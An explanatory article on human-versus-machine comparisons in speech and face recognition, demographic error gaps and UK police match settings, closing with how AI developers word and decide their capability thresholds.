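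This is weaker evidence of stagnation than it sounds, because with 16 systems, a correlation between release date and gap has to exceed about 0.5 to be significant, so a moderate improvement could go unnoticed. Picking the worst of up to 22 accents also makes the gaps wider than they would be for a typical accent. Neither Metzger and colleagues nor Ginjala and colleagues tested human listeners, who may also struggle with an unfamiliar accent. Their audits therefore show that the systems serve speakers unequally, but not which accents the systems recognize less accurately than people do.

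Developers often don't check how well their systems handle different accents. Metzger and colleagues found that only 12 of the 61 evaluations published with these systems considered a variety of accents. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) notes that North American and British English dominate the recordings used in a popular public ranking of speech recognisers.

Current voice assistants are also less accurate for some accents. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) tested how well OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live answered spoken questions. The OpenAI model got 93.8% right for a general American accent and 88.1% for a Mandarin accent, and the Google model got 94.6% and 89.8%. Both models gave nearly twice as many wrong answers for the Mandarin accent.

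Training on the neglected speech helps considerably. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) describes using a classifier to find recordings of the dialect in a large pool of audio. Further training on those recordings cut one recogniser's relative disparity against the dialect by 38.9%. For Jamaican Patois, *TRIDENT* (2025) cites a study in which the standard Whisper Large got 89% of words wrong, while a smaller Whisper trained on Patois got 30% wrong, which is still much too inaccurate for most uses.

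Some failures that look like poor recognition happen before the audio reaches the recogniser. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) found that current dictation systems got 0.8–2.5% of words wrong in normal speech, but that four of them left out 26–32% of whispered words. In the version of Qwen tested, a separate program that detects when someone is speaking had discarded much of the whispering. Relaxing the detector's settings, without changing the recogniser, cut the missing words from 32.2% to 5.7%.

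## The claims of superhuman face matching

In 2014, researchers claimed that machines were better than people at matching faces, a year before the ImageNet claims and two years before the ones about telephone calls. They compared their systems with a human score of 97.53%. The people who got that score saw photographs with nearly everything except the face blacked out. People who saw the whole photographs scored 99.20%.

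### Six thousand pairs of photographs

Huang, Ramesh and colleagues introduced the test, known as LFW, in *Labeled Faces in the Wild*. It uses 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, taken from news articles on the web. A system is given two photographs of faces that were not in its training data and has to classify them as the same person or two different people. The final test has 6,000 pairs, half of each kind, so guessing would score 50%.

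Most earlier collections came from laboratories that controlled the pose and the lighting. News photographs vary much more, but they are still a narrow sample. Huang and colleagues warned that few were taken in very poor light, and that the software they used to find faces missed most side views. *DeepFace* (Taigman, Yang and colleagues, 2014) reports that the people in them are celebrities, about 75% of them men, and that professionals took most of the pictures.

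Unlike ImageNet's organisers, Huang and colleagues published their test labels. They asked researchers to develop their systems on other pairs and to use the final 6,000 only once if possible, and trusted them to comply.

The human scores come from *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification* (Kumar, Berg and colleagues, 2009). Workers on Mechanical Turk rated how confident they were that each pair of photographs showed the same person, and the researchers averaged ten workers' ratings for every pair. They ran the test three times, showing different parts of the photographs each time.

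| What people saw | Accuracy | Mistakes in 6,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The whole photograph | 99.20% | 48 |
| Only the face | 97.53% | 148 |
| Everything except the face | 94.27% | 344 |

The best program in the same paper scored 85.29%, nine points below people who couldn't see the faces. Those people could use the setting, such as a sports match or a press conference, and photographs of the same person sometimes had the same background. Kumar and colleagues concluded that face recognition software should ignore everything outside the face, because these clues would not help in real use. For software that follows this advice, 97.53% is the fairer human baseline. But it doesn't measure how well people match photographs, because they normally see the whole picture.

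Even 97.53% probably overstates how well one person can match the faces of strangers. Averaging ten people's ratings cancels out many individual mistakes, and the workers must have recognised some of the celebrities. Many of the different-person pairs were also easy. Kumar and colleagues noticed that earlier programs had confused men with women and young people with old ones, mistakes that a person would rarely make.

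People do much worse on tests that use unfamiliar faces and score each person separately. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of these. On the Glasgow Face Matching Test, which uses sharp, well-lit frontal photographs taken in a single session, 300 untrained people averaged 89.9%. On the Kent Face Matching Test, where the two photographs of a person were taken about nine months apart on average, 60 untrained people averaged 66%. In both tests, the pairs of different people were chosen to look alike, unlike those in LFW.

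### The first claims to have passed people

Facebook built DeepFace, a neural network, and trained it on four million photographs of more than 4,000 people. It scored 97.35% on LFW, and Taigman and colleagues placed it "at the brink of human level accuracy". It made 159 mistakes, compared with 148 for people who saw only the face, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But people who saw the whole photograph made fewer than a third as many mistakes as DeepFace.

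*Surpassing Human-Level Face Verification Performance on LFW with GaussianFace* (Lu and Tang, 2014) announced the first system to beat people. GaussianFace combined training photographs from several sources and scored 98.52%, or 89 mistakes. People who saw cropped pictures scored 97.53%, which the abstract calls "human-level performance" without mentioning the cropping. GaussianFace's lead over that score is too large to be luck, so the claim was true for people who saw only faces, but it was false for people who saw the whole photograph, who made only 48 mistakes. Microsoft's speech researchers weakened their parity claim before it appeared in a journal, but Lu and Tang (2015) kept theirs in the published version.

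A year later, a system passed the higher human score too. *Naive-Deep Face Recognition* (Zhou, Cao and Yin, 2015) reported 99.50% for a system built at the Chinese company Megvii. The system made 30 mistakes, 18 fewer than people who saw whole photographs, a difference barely larger than chance would explain. The same paper showed that this score was a poor guide to how well the system worked in a practical use of face recognition.

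### What a near-perfect score could not show

Zhou and colleagues also tested the system on a task like a security check, using photographs of Chinese people that they had collected offline. A false match would let an impostor through, so they set the system to a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. At that setting, it recognised only 66% of the same-person pairs, which means it would have turned away about one honest customer in three. They wrote that their "beyond human" system "does not really work as it seems".

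LFW could not have revealed this problem, because it is too small. Zhang (2023), in *A Study on the Impact of Face Image Quality on Face Recognition*, cites the test's limit of 3,000 different-person pairs as one reason to doubt the claims of superhuman accuracy. If a system has a false positive rate of f, and n different-person pairs are independent of each other,

chance of no false matches = (1 − f)ⁿ

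On 3,000 different-person pairs, a system that wrongly matches 1 pair in 1,000 has a 5% chance of making no false matches. A perfect score therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the false positive rate is below about 1 in 1,000, which is a hundred times the rate Megvii needed. The test can hardly distinguish a system with a rate of 1 in 10,000, which would get a perfect score 74% of the time, from one with a rate of 1 in 100,000, which would get it 97% of the time. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence would require about 300,000 different-person pairs without a false match.

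If half of Megvii's 30 mistakes on LFW were false matches, its false positive rate was 1 in 200. Overall accuracy gives false matches and missed matches equal weight, which suits a test with equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs. A security check needs a much stricter threshold for declaring a match, which also misses more true matches.

The photographs differed as well. Megvii's engineers had trained the system on web photographs of celebrities, who tend to be young, smiling and wearing makeup. The system had trouble with the Chinese photographs when a person's two pictures were taken at different ages. Zhou and colleagues changed the photographs and the match setting at the same time, so their result doesn't show how much each change contributed to the drop.

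*The MegaFace Benchmark* (Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, Seitz and colleagues, 2015) made the same point that year by having systems search for a person among up to a million photographs of other people. Systems that scored above 95% on LFW put the right person first only 35–75% of the time in the full search. By then, 11 systems had passed 99% on LFW, and the best had reached 99.77%, or about 14 mistakes. Five pairs in LFW are mislabeled, so up to five of those mistakes may have been correct answers. The larger search could still separate the best systems after LFW no longer could.

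### Testing people only on the machine's mistakes

Zhou and colleagues argued that Megvii's system was still far behind people on the Chinese photographs. They showed people all the pairs that the system had got wrong, and the average of ten sets of answers was right for 90% of them. But this doesn't compare the accuracy of people and the system, because nobody tested people on the pairs that the system had got right.

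Suppose the system saw 1,000 same-person pairs, accepted 660 and missed 340. People who solved 90% of the missed pairs would get 306 right. We don't know how many of the other 660 they would get right, or how often they would wrongly match two different people. If nearly all the system's failures were missed matches, a person who answered "same" every time would have solved nearly all of them, but would also accept every impostor.

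A fair comparison would hold people to the same false positive rate as the machine, which is hardly practical because a person who spent ten seconds on each of 300,000 different-person pairs would need more than 800 hours. The 90% figure suggests that the photographs in most of the failures contained enough information for people to match them, but it doesn't show that people would have done better than the machine at the security check.

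Zhang's study repeated the mistake by testing 20 people on 400 pairs that a system called VGGFace had all got wrong. The system's score was therefore 0% by design, while random guessing would have scored about 50%. A majority vote of the people got 84% right on pairs from one collection and 57% on pairs from another. Zhang concluded from these scores that people outperform the machine by a wide margin and that claims of superhuman accuracy are too optimistic.

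### Forensic examiners and twenty difficult pairs

*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) tested people and algorithms on the same pairs of faces. Two of the groups tested compare faces for a living. Forensic examiners make slow, detailed comparisons that courts can use as evidence, while forensic reviewers make faster ones to produce leads for investigators. The other groups were super-recognisers, who have an unusual natural talent for faces; fingerprint examiners, who have forensic training but not in faces; and students.

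The test had only 20 pairs, 12 of the same person and 8 of different people, because the examiners were willing to compare only that many in three months. They worked in their own laboratories with their usual tools. The other groups also had three months, except for the students, who did the test in one sitting. Everyone rated each pair from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person). None of the four algorithms had been trained on photographs from this collection.

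The measure was the area under the curve, or AUC. It can be calculated by comparing every same-person pair with every different-person pair:

AUC = comparisons in which the same-person pair gets the higher rating ÷ all comparisons

A tie counts as half. Guessing gives about 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Group or algorithm | Number tested | AUC (median for people) |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
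| Forensic reviewers | 30 | 0.87 |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |
| Algorithm from 2015 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Algorithm from 2016 | 1 | 0.76 |
| First algorithm from 2017 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Second algorithm from 2017 | 1 | 0.96 |

In two years, the algorithms went from the level of a typical student to slightly above that of a typical examiner. The best one beat 73% of all the face specialists, though 35% of the examiners outscored it. Scores varied widely within each group. Every specialist group had at least one member who scored below the median student, and every group except the students had someone who made no errors.

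The machine's lead over the median examiner is tiny. Comparing each of the 12 same-person pairs with each of the 8 different-person pairs gives 96 comparisons. An AUC of 0.96 means that about 92 of these are ranked correctly, and 0.93 means about 89. By a standard formula, the choice of pairs alone gives the machine's score a standard error of about 0.04, which is larger than its lead. The result therefore supports a tie with the typical examiner. The lead over students is much firmer, because the best algorithm matched a student at the 98th percentile. The students had less time, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since examiners had also beaten students in earlier tests that allowed everyone at most 30 seconds per pair.

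The result is hard to extend to ordinary photographs because of how the researchers chose the pairs. They started with 9,307 pictures taken at the University of Notre Dame and kept pairs that had fooled students tested earlier, algorithms from 2006, or both. They then sorted the pairs by difficulty, using examiners' results from an earlier test. Showing people only the pairs a machine got wrong favours people. If pairs are chosen because people found them hard, the test can favour a new machine that wasn't used to choose them. Most of the faces also belonged to white men, and accuracy can differ by race and sex.

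AUC is also a poor measure of rare false matches, the problem Megvii ran into. Nguyen, Phillips and Tang (2023) point out in *A Covariate-Adjusted Homogeneity Test with Application to Facial Recognition Accuracy Assessment* that the 2018 study measured the groups' accuracy only by AUC, while people who use face recognition care most about accuracy at low false positive rates. Eight different-person pairs are too few to measure such rates for any one person. Someone who made no false matches on those eight might still make them on up to 31% of similar pairs.

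Pooling the ratings within each group gives a rough estimate of how often people made confident mistakes. The examiners gave different-person pairs the highest rating, +3, in 0.9% of cases, or about four times in 456. That is a low rate for pairs this difficult, but about 900 times the rate that Megvii's security check allowed. Students made these mistakes much more often.

Different kinds of experts also use the rating scale differently, even if they are about equally accurate. In *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022), examiners used the whole scale and agreed with each other more, while super-recognisers' ratings clustered at the confident ends. It is unsettled which group is more accurate. On a different test, in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven super-recognisers averaged 97%, forensic examiners 90% and students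 82%. Neither study found a statistically significant difference in accuracy between super-recognisers and examiners.

### People and machines together

Phillips and colleagues also converted an algorithm's similarity scores to the seven-point scale and averaged them with one person's ratings. An examiner combined with the best algorithm had a median AUC of 1.0, better than two examiners combined. An examiner combined with the 2016 algorithm did about as well as two examiners, and adding the 2015 algorithm didn't help.

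Averaging works best when the contributors make different mistakes, because they can then correct each other. Phillips and colleagues took the result as a sign that people and machines have different strengths. Combining people also helped, with a median AUC of 1.0 for four examiners or three super-recognisers. Ten students together reached 0.88, compared with 0.68 for one student, which suggests that Kumar and colleagues may have overstated individual people's accuracy on LFW by averaging ten workers. The test had only 20 pairs, so a team with an AUC of 1.0 could still make mistakes, and the test was too short to show which of the perfect teams was best.

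### Poor photographs

Machines have since become very good at searching large collections of clear photographs. Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and colleagues cite a NIST evaluation in which recognition reached about 90% among 1.6 million people in visa photographs, mugshots and similar pictures. In 2025, Merino and colleagues cited NIST's 2019 evaluation for "near-perfect accuracy" on high-quality images. Surveillance cameras often produce much worse pictures, and a person then has to check the matches the software suggests.

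Merino and colleagues tested how well 100 untrained students and university employees could match faces. Each person saw 320 pairs of mugshots and had 15 seconds per pair. One photograph in each pair was sharp, and the researchers had reduced the resolution of the other so that the pupils were 5 to 30 pixels apart. They gave the same pairs to ArcFace, a leading face recognition model, at a setting meant to allow one false match in 10,000.

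| Pixels between the pupils | People | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 26.6% |

ArcFace was far ahead of people at every size except the smallest, even though the researchers had used ArcFace to pick pairs that were difficult for it. People could answer "unsure", which didn't count as correct, so the scoring explains part of the gap, but it can't explain most of it. The confidence scores that Merino and colleagues report imply that at most about 21% of answers at 30 pixels were "unsure". If people had guessed on all of those pairs, they would have reached about 77% at best, still 20 points behind ArcFace.

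At 5 pixels, the same calculation gives people about 51%, no better than guessing. ArcFace did worse than guessing, so people's higher score at this size is not evidence of skill. ArcFace accepted 21 of the 32 different-person pairs as matches, at a setting meant to make false matches extremely rare. A setting that is safe for clear photographs can evidently fail on very small faces.

People's confidence barely fell as the pictures got worse. On a scale where 100% means a definite "yes" or "no" every time, it was 79% at 30 pixels and 77% at 10 pixels, where their accuracy was about 51%. An untrained person who checks a machine's suggested match on such a picture may therefore add confidence without adding much accuracy.

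Merino and colleagues did not test forensic examiners or super-recognisers. They describe an earlier experiment with surveillance pictures, by Norell and colleagues, in which even trained experts' accuracy fell from 94–99% on the best images to 45–54% on the worst. But those experts and ArcFace saw different photographs, so their scores can't be compared directly. The 2025 result shows that a machine can greatly outperform untrained people on small, blurred faces, but not whether it would also beat an examiner with the usual tools and several weeks to use them.

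## Unequal error rates in face recognition and the police match setting

The claims of superhuman face matching each relied on one score for all the faces in a test. A system can score very well and still wrongly match people from one group a hundred times as often as people from another. The number of wrong matches depends on the match setting, which the operator chooses. In 2024 British police chiefs raised the setting to reduce this problem, then reversed the decision a month later because the system was producing fewer leads.

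### Guessing a person's sex and matching identities

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is one of the best-known studies of bias in face software. It tested programs from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii that classify faces as male or female, which is a different task from face recognition. The test used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted by skin tone. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

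A program that guesses a person's sex from a single photograph never compares two faces, so its error rate is weak evidence about face recognition. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) complained in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* that people widely cited studies of such programs as evidence against face recognition, which those studies had not tested.

Grother and colleagues at NIST tested matching itself. They ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were mugshots and pictures from border crossings and applications for visas or immigration benefits.

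Rates of missed matches usually differed between groups by less than a factor of three, but false positive rates often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100. On the immigration photographs, false positive rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. On the mugshots, they were highest for American Indians. With most algorithms, false positives were two to five times as common among women as among men.

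Grother and colleagues did not investigate the causes, but one result suggests that training data matters. Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white faces.

Some algorithms for searching databases, including one from the company Idemia, had no detectable gap in false positives. A large gap is common but not inevitable, so an operator needs results for the particular algorithm in use. The study left out pictures from the web and surveillance cameras.

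The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* argues that the error rates were low even where the ratios between groups were large. On the mugshots, only four of 116 algorithms wrongly matched more than 1% of pairs in any group. One algorithm that NIST used as an example had a false positive rate of 0.025% for Black men and 0.1% for Black women.

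Rates like these may be tolerable when a system compares a traveller with one passport photograph, but they are much too high for searching a large database. NIST estimates the risk with the same formula that applied to LFW's pairs. If the false positive rate is f and the database holds N photographs of other people, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ. With only 1,000 photographs, a rate of 0.025% gives a 22% chance of a false match, and a rate of 0.1% gives a 63% chance. The operator of a large database therefore has to choose a much higher match setting and so misses more true matches. The formula assumes that the system compares the new picture with each stored one separately, but a significant minority of search algorithms do not.

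### Why one match setting gives unequal rates

Most operators use the same match setting for everyone. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false positive rates then differ between groups because an algorithm scores two different people from one group as more similar than two different people from another. This can happen if the developer trained the algorithm on too few faces from the first group.

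In an invented example, the similarity scores for pairs of different people follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average score is 0.3 in group A and 0.4 in group B.

| Match setting | False positive rate, group A | False positive rate, group B | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 7 |
| 0.6 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 17 |
| 0.7 | 0.003% | 0.13% | 43 |

B's scores are always 0.1 higher, whatever the match setting. But raising the setting increases the ratio between the two groups' false positive rates and reduces the difference between them. A description of the gap therefore needs to include both groups' rates and the match setting.

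Grother and colleagues criticised academic studies that compare groups' missed matches at equal false positive rates. Equalising those rates requires a different match setting for each group, so these studies hide the gap in false positive rates that a real operator would see with a single setting.

The choice of test pairs can also hide false matches. Grother and colleagues cite a US Department of Homeland Security study in which a leading commercial algorithm produced about 100 times as many false matches on pairs of different people of the same age, sex and race as on random pairs. A test with many easy pairs, such as a young man and an old woman, makes any system look safer than it would be against an impostor who resembles the person.

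### The test of Britain's police database

British police use face recognition to search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs taken in custody. An operator submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera or a doorbell, and the system returns the most similar custody photographs. Police run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the system. A trained operator and then an investigating officer must check any match, and the police are supposed to treat it as a lead that needs other evidence.

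The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test. The laboratory, which specialises in measurement, recruited 401 people from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. It searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, divided equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. The database contained a photograph of the person in 3,513 searches and didn't in 3,914.

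When the person is not in the database, every candidate is a mistake. The false positive identification rate is the share of these searches that return at least one candidate above the match setting. It differs from the false positive rate defined earlier because it counts whole searches instead of single comparisons.

| Match setting | True matches found (all groups) | False positives, white | False positives, Asian | False positives, Black | False positives, Black women |
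|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a match setting of 0.80, the error rate for Black people was about 140 times the rate for white people. At 0.70 it was about four times as high, but the difference had grown from 5 percentage points to 39. In the invented example, the ratio also shrinks while the difference grows.

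The ratio of 140 is very imprecise. The white rate of 0.04% has a standard error of 0.04%, as it would if it came from a single false match, so one or two more false matches would have cut the ratio by half or more. The gap itself is not in doubt, because chance would produce one this large in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tests.

The average for Black people also combines very different rates for women and men. At 0.80, the rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. Among Asian people, men had the higher rate, 5.3% compared with 3.0% for women, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

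A setting of 0.90 removed all the false positives, but the algorithm then missed people in some groups more often than in others. It found 97.9% of the Asian people who were in the database, 91.3% of the white people and 86.9% of the Black people. A miss may help a guilty suspect, but police also use these searches to identify missing and dead people, and a miss can leave them unidentified.

False matches mainly harm people already in the database, who may come under suspicion because they look like somebody else. These people usually belong to the same group as the person in the search picture. The laboratory estimated each group's share of the false matches if the police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. At a setting of 0.70, Black women would make up 9% of the wrong top candidates but 1% of the arrests, while white men would make up 29% of the wrong top candidates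 and 69% of the arrests. The real imbalance may be smaller, because the test database contained equal numbers of Black women and white men, and the police database probably has far fewer Black women than white men.

The laboratory calls a system equitable if the differences between groups are absent, inconsequential for the people affected, or not statistically significant. The last criterion is weak because a smaller test is less likely to find a significant difference. At the 0.85 setting, for example, the 1.2% rate for Black women came from only 60 women, and the laboratory found that the differences were too small to be significant.

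### Raising the match setting and lowering it again

Wilding and Boffey, who obtained internal documents, report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher match setting, which greatly reduced the bias. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month. The documents describe "a once effective tactic" that now "returned results of limited benefit".

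The higher setting cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, about 10,500 fewer searches would return a possible match each month.

The strength of the police objection depends on how many of the lost leads were correct. In the laboratory's test, raising the match setting from 0.80 to 0.90 eliminated every false positive and lost only about 7 true matches in 100. If police searches gave similar results, most of the lost leads were probably wrong, and losing them was an improvement. But the test used good photographs, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. True matches get lower scores on blurred security camera pictures, so the higher setting could have lost many of them as well. Wilding and Boffey don't report how many of the lost leads were correct, so the drop from 56% to 14% can't show whether the objection was sound.

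The Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which setting the police were using. According to the Home Office's summary, the operational setting found over 99% of true matches. In the laboratory's test, the share was 99.0% at 0.80 and 97.4% at 0.85. The police were therefore probably using a setting of about 0.80 or lower, where the gaps between groups are large. The summary describes the bias as occurring "in a limited set of circumstances".

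The police database is also about 100 times as large as the one in the test. If the false positive rate per comparison stayed the same, the overall false positive identification rate at 0.80 would rise from 2.7% to about 94% under NIST's formula. The true figure must have been lower, since only 56% of police searches returned any match, correct or not. Poor pictures and a different mix of people in the database could explain this. Still, the percentages from the test could seriously understate how often a search of the full database returns the wrong person.

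By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to the documents that Wilding and Boffey saw. Nobody knows how many people the police questioned after a false match.

### The replacement algorithm and the events of 2026

The Home Office published the test results in December 2025, more than a year after the police chiefs learned of the bias. It had already bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory tested the new algorithm on the same people as the old one and reported the results in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025).

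Idemia's algorithm uses a different scale for its scores. The highest score for a wrong person was 3,051, and the lowest score for the right person was 3,981. Any match setting between the two therefore gave no false positives and no missed matches for any group.

The new algorithm's error rates also differed much less between groups when the laboratory deliberately chose a setting low enough to cause mistakes. The table compares the two algorithms at settings where their overall false positive identification rates were similar.

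| | Old algorithm, setting 0.80 | Idemia's algorithm, setting 2,212 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| White people | 0.04% | 1.5% |
| Asian people | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Black people | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |

None of the differences in error rate between groups at this setting was statistically significant for Idemia's algorithm. Its error rate for white people was higher than the old algorithm's, but a slightly higher setting would reduce it, and the police could use a setting above 3,051.

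The perfect result applies only to clear photographs and a database of 180,000, and both limits matter, as they did for the old algorithm. The test also had too few people in each group to measure rare errors. In roughly 600 searches for Black women, a system with a false positive identification rate of 0.5% would have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes. The wide gap between the scores of true and wrong matches makes a rate that high unlikely on photographs like these, but a blurred picture could lower a true match's score into the range of the wrong ones.

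The Home Office planned to try the new algorithm in police work in early 2026. In November 2026, the police inspectorate found that the algorithm used for searches was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article on the inspectors' report. Some investigators didn't know that a match was only a lead, and some acted on matches without enough further checking. Operators had also submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several people. The Home Office had defended the old algorithm by arguing that human checks kept its bias from affecting investigations, and these findings weaken that defence.

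Police also use live face recognition, which compares passers-by with a list of wanted people. *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, reports that Essex Police paused its live system after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias. The match setting affects error rates in these systems too. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* describes an earlier test of NEC software in which false positives became more common at settings of 0.58 and 0.56 and a significant imbalance between groups began to appear.

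On 4 November 2026 the government promised a new law on police use of face recognition. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes an independent body with powers to monitor the police and enforce standards. That body could specify how large a gap in error rates between groups is tolerable. Grother and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had formally set such a limit for any use of face recognition.

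### People also recognise other races less well

People are generally better at recognising faces of their own race than faces of other races, which psychologists call the other-race effect. As with accents in speech recognition, a fair comparison must test people and machines on the same material.

*Human-Machine Comparison for Cross-Race Face Verification* (Jeckeln, Marquis and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier study that compared people with face recognition algorithms from 2006. One set of algorithms came from Western countries and the other from East Asia. Each set did much worse on faces from the other region, while people had only a small advantage with faces of their own race. People also beat the algorithms in every condition.

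Jeckeln and colleagues then ran a similar comparison with modern systems, using Black and white faces. They started with photographs from the University of Notre Dame and used the public 2019 model ArcFace to find difficult pairs, in which it scored different people as similar or the same person as dissimilar. They showed the resulting 83 pairs to 37 untrained people and kept the 20 pairs these people found hardest, half of Black faces and half of white faces.

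The final results cover 54 Black and 51 white participants, who had no time limit. The measure is AUC, which Phillips and colleagues also used in their test of forensic examiners. Guessing gives an AUC of about 0.5.

| | Black faces | White faces |
|---|---|---|
| Black participants (median) | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| White participants (median) | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Idemia's system | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Rank One Computing's system | 1.0 | 1.0 |
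| ArcFace | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The two leading systems made no errors, while people did only somewhat better than guessing. But the researchers chose pairs that people had got wrong, and the 37 people whose mistakes determined the choice were also among the 105 in the results. The human scores are therefore lower than they would be on ordinary pairs. ArcFace's worse-than-guessing scores are an extreme case of the same problem.

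Nearly all the participants also took Phillips and colleagues' 20-pair test, which provides a partial check because the researchers had not built it from these people's mistakes. The participants' median AUC was 0.60, and the two systems again made no errors. Phillips and colleagues had also looked for difficult pairs, so this test doesn't measure performance on ordinary photographs either. Together, the tests are good evidence that these systems beat untrained people at matching difficult frontal photographs, but they exaggerate the size of the lead.

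The cross-race test can't show whether machines are fairer than people. The researchers chose pairs that were about equally hard for both groups of participants and for both groups of faces, which removed the other-race effect by design. The systems' equal scores are weak evidence because only five pairs per race showed different people. AUC also measures only how well a system ranks pairs within a group. A system could rank both groups perfectly and still give Black faces higher similarity scores overall, so a single match setting would produce more false matches for them. Jeckeln and colleagues warn that their results don't show that face recognition is now racially equitable.

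Another public model did show a gap on the same 20 pairs, with an AUC of 1.0 on white faces and 0.72 on Black ones. As in NIST's tests, the size of the gap depended on the algorithm.

The test is still relevant to the human checks that British police rely on. A false match from a database search is a pair of different people whom an algorithm found unusually similar, much like the different-person pairs that Jeckeln and colleagues selected. Untrained people often got such pairs wrong. British operators are trained, and officers can look for other evidence, so they may do better. But a check that works well on random pairs of faces could still fail on the pairs that a search produces.

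## How developers have declared capability thresholds crossed

British police chiefs chose the match setting for their searches, judged its effects and reversed their own decision. AI developers have at least as much control over capability thresholds. Each company writes its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether a model has crossed one. The company may announce that the model has a dangerous ability, or only that it can't rule this out, and journalists easily confuse the two.

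### How three companies word their thresholds

The table paraphrases the main thresholds of three companies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for each danger, High and Critical. Anthropic's entries come from version 3.4 of its policy, except the cyberattack entry, which comes from version 2.2. Google DeepMind's entries come from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

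| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Significant help to people with basic training in making known weapons; separately, standing in for scarce experts on novel ones | High: meaningful help to novices in making known weapons. Critical: enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or making one without human help | Help to people with low or medium resources that adds to expected harm on a severe scale |
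| Cyberattack | A subject to investigate, with no formal threshold | High: automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Critical: exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devising and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets | Help with high-impact attacks that adds to expected harm on a severe scale |
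| Automated AI research | Replacing all research staff at up to about five times the cost, or doubling the pace of progress | High: as useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research scientist, or progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months | Substantially faster AI progress, or automating any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost |

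Words such as "meaningful", "many" and "substantially" leave a lot to judgement, and no test directly measures what they describe. OpenAI therefore gives many of its tests a warning score, which it calls an "indicative threshold". A model that passes several warning scores may have crossed the capability threshold, but people still have to decide whether it has. Google DeepMind sets early warnings that should go off before a model reaches the threshold.

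At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the company's leaders can approve or reject, and a board committee oversees those leaders. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. Google DeepMind relies on internal safety councils. At all three companies, the people who decide whether a model is dangerous work for the business that wants to sell it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denied.

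OpenAI's requirements depend on which threshold a model crosses. A model rated High in biology or cyberattack must be protected against theft, and must have safeguards against misuse before release. A model rated High in AI research needs only the protection against theft. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

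### The precautionary decisions of 2025

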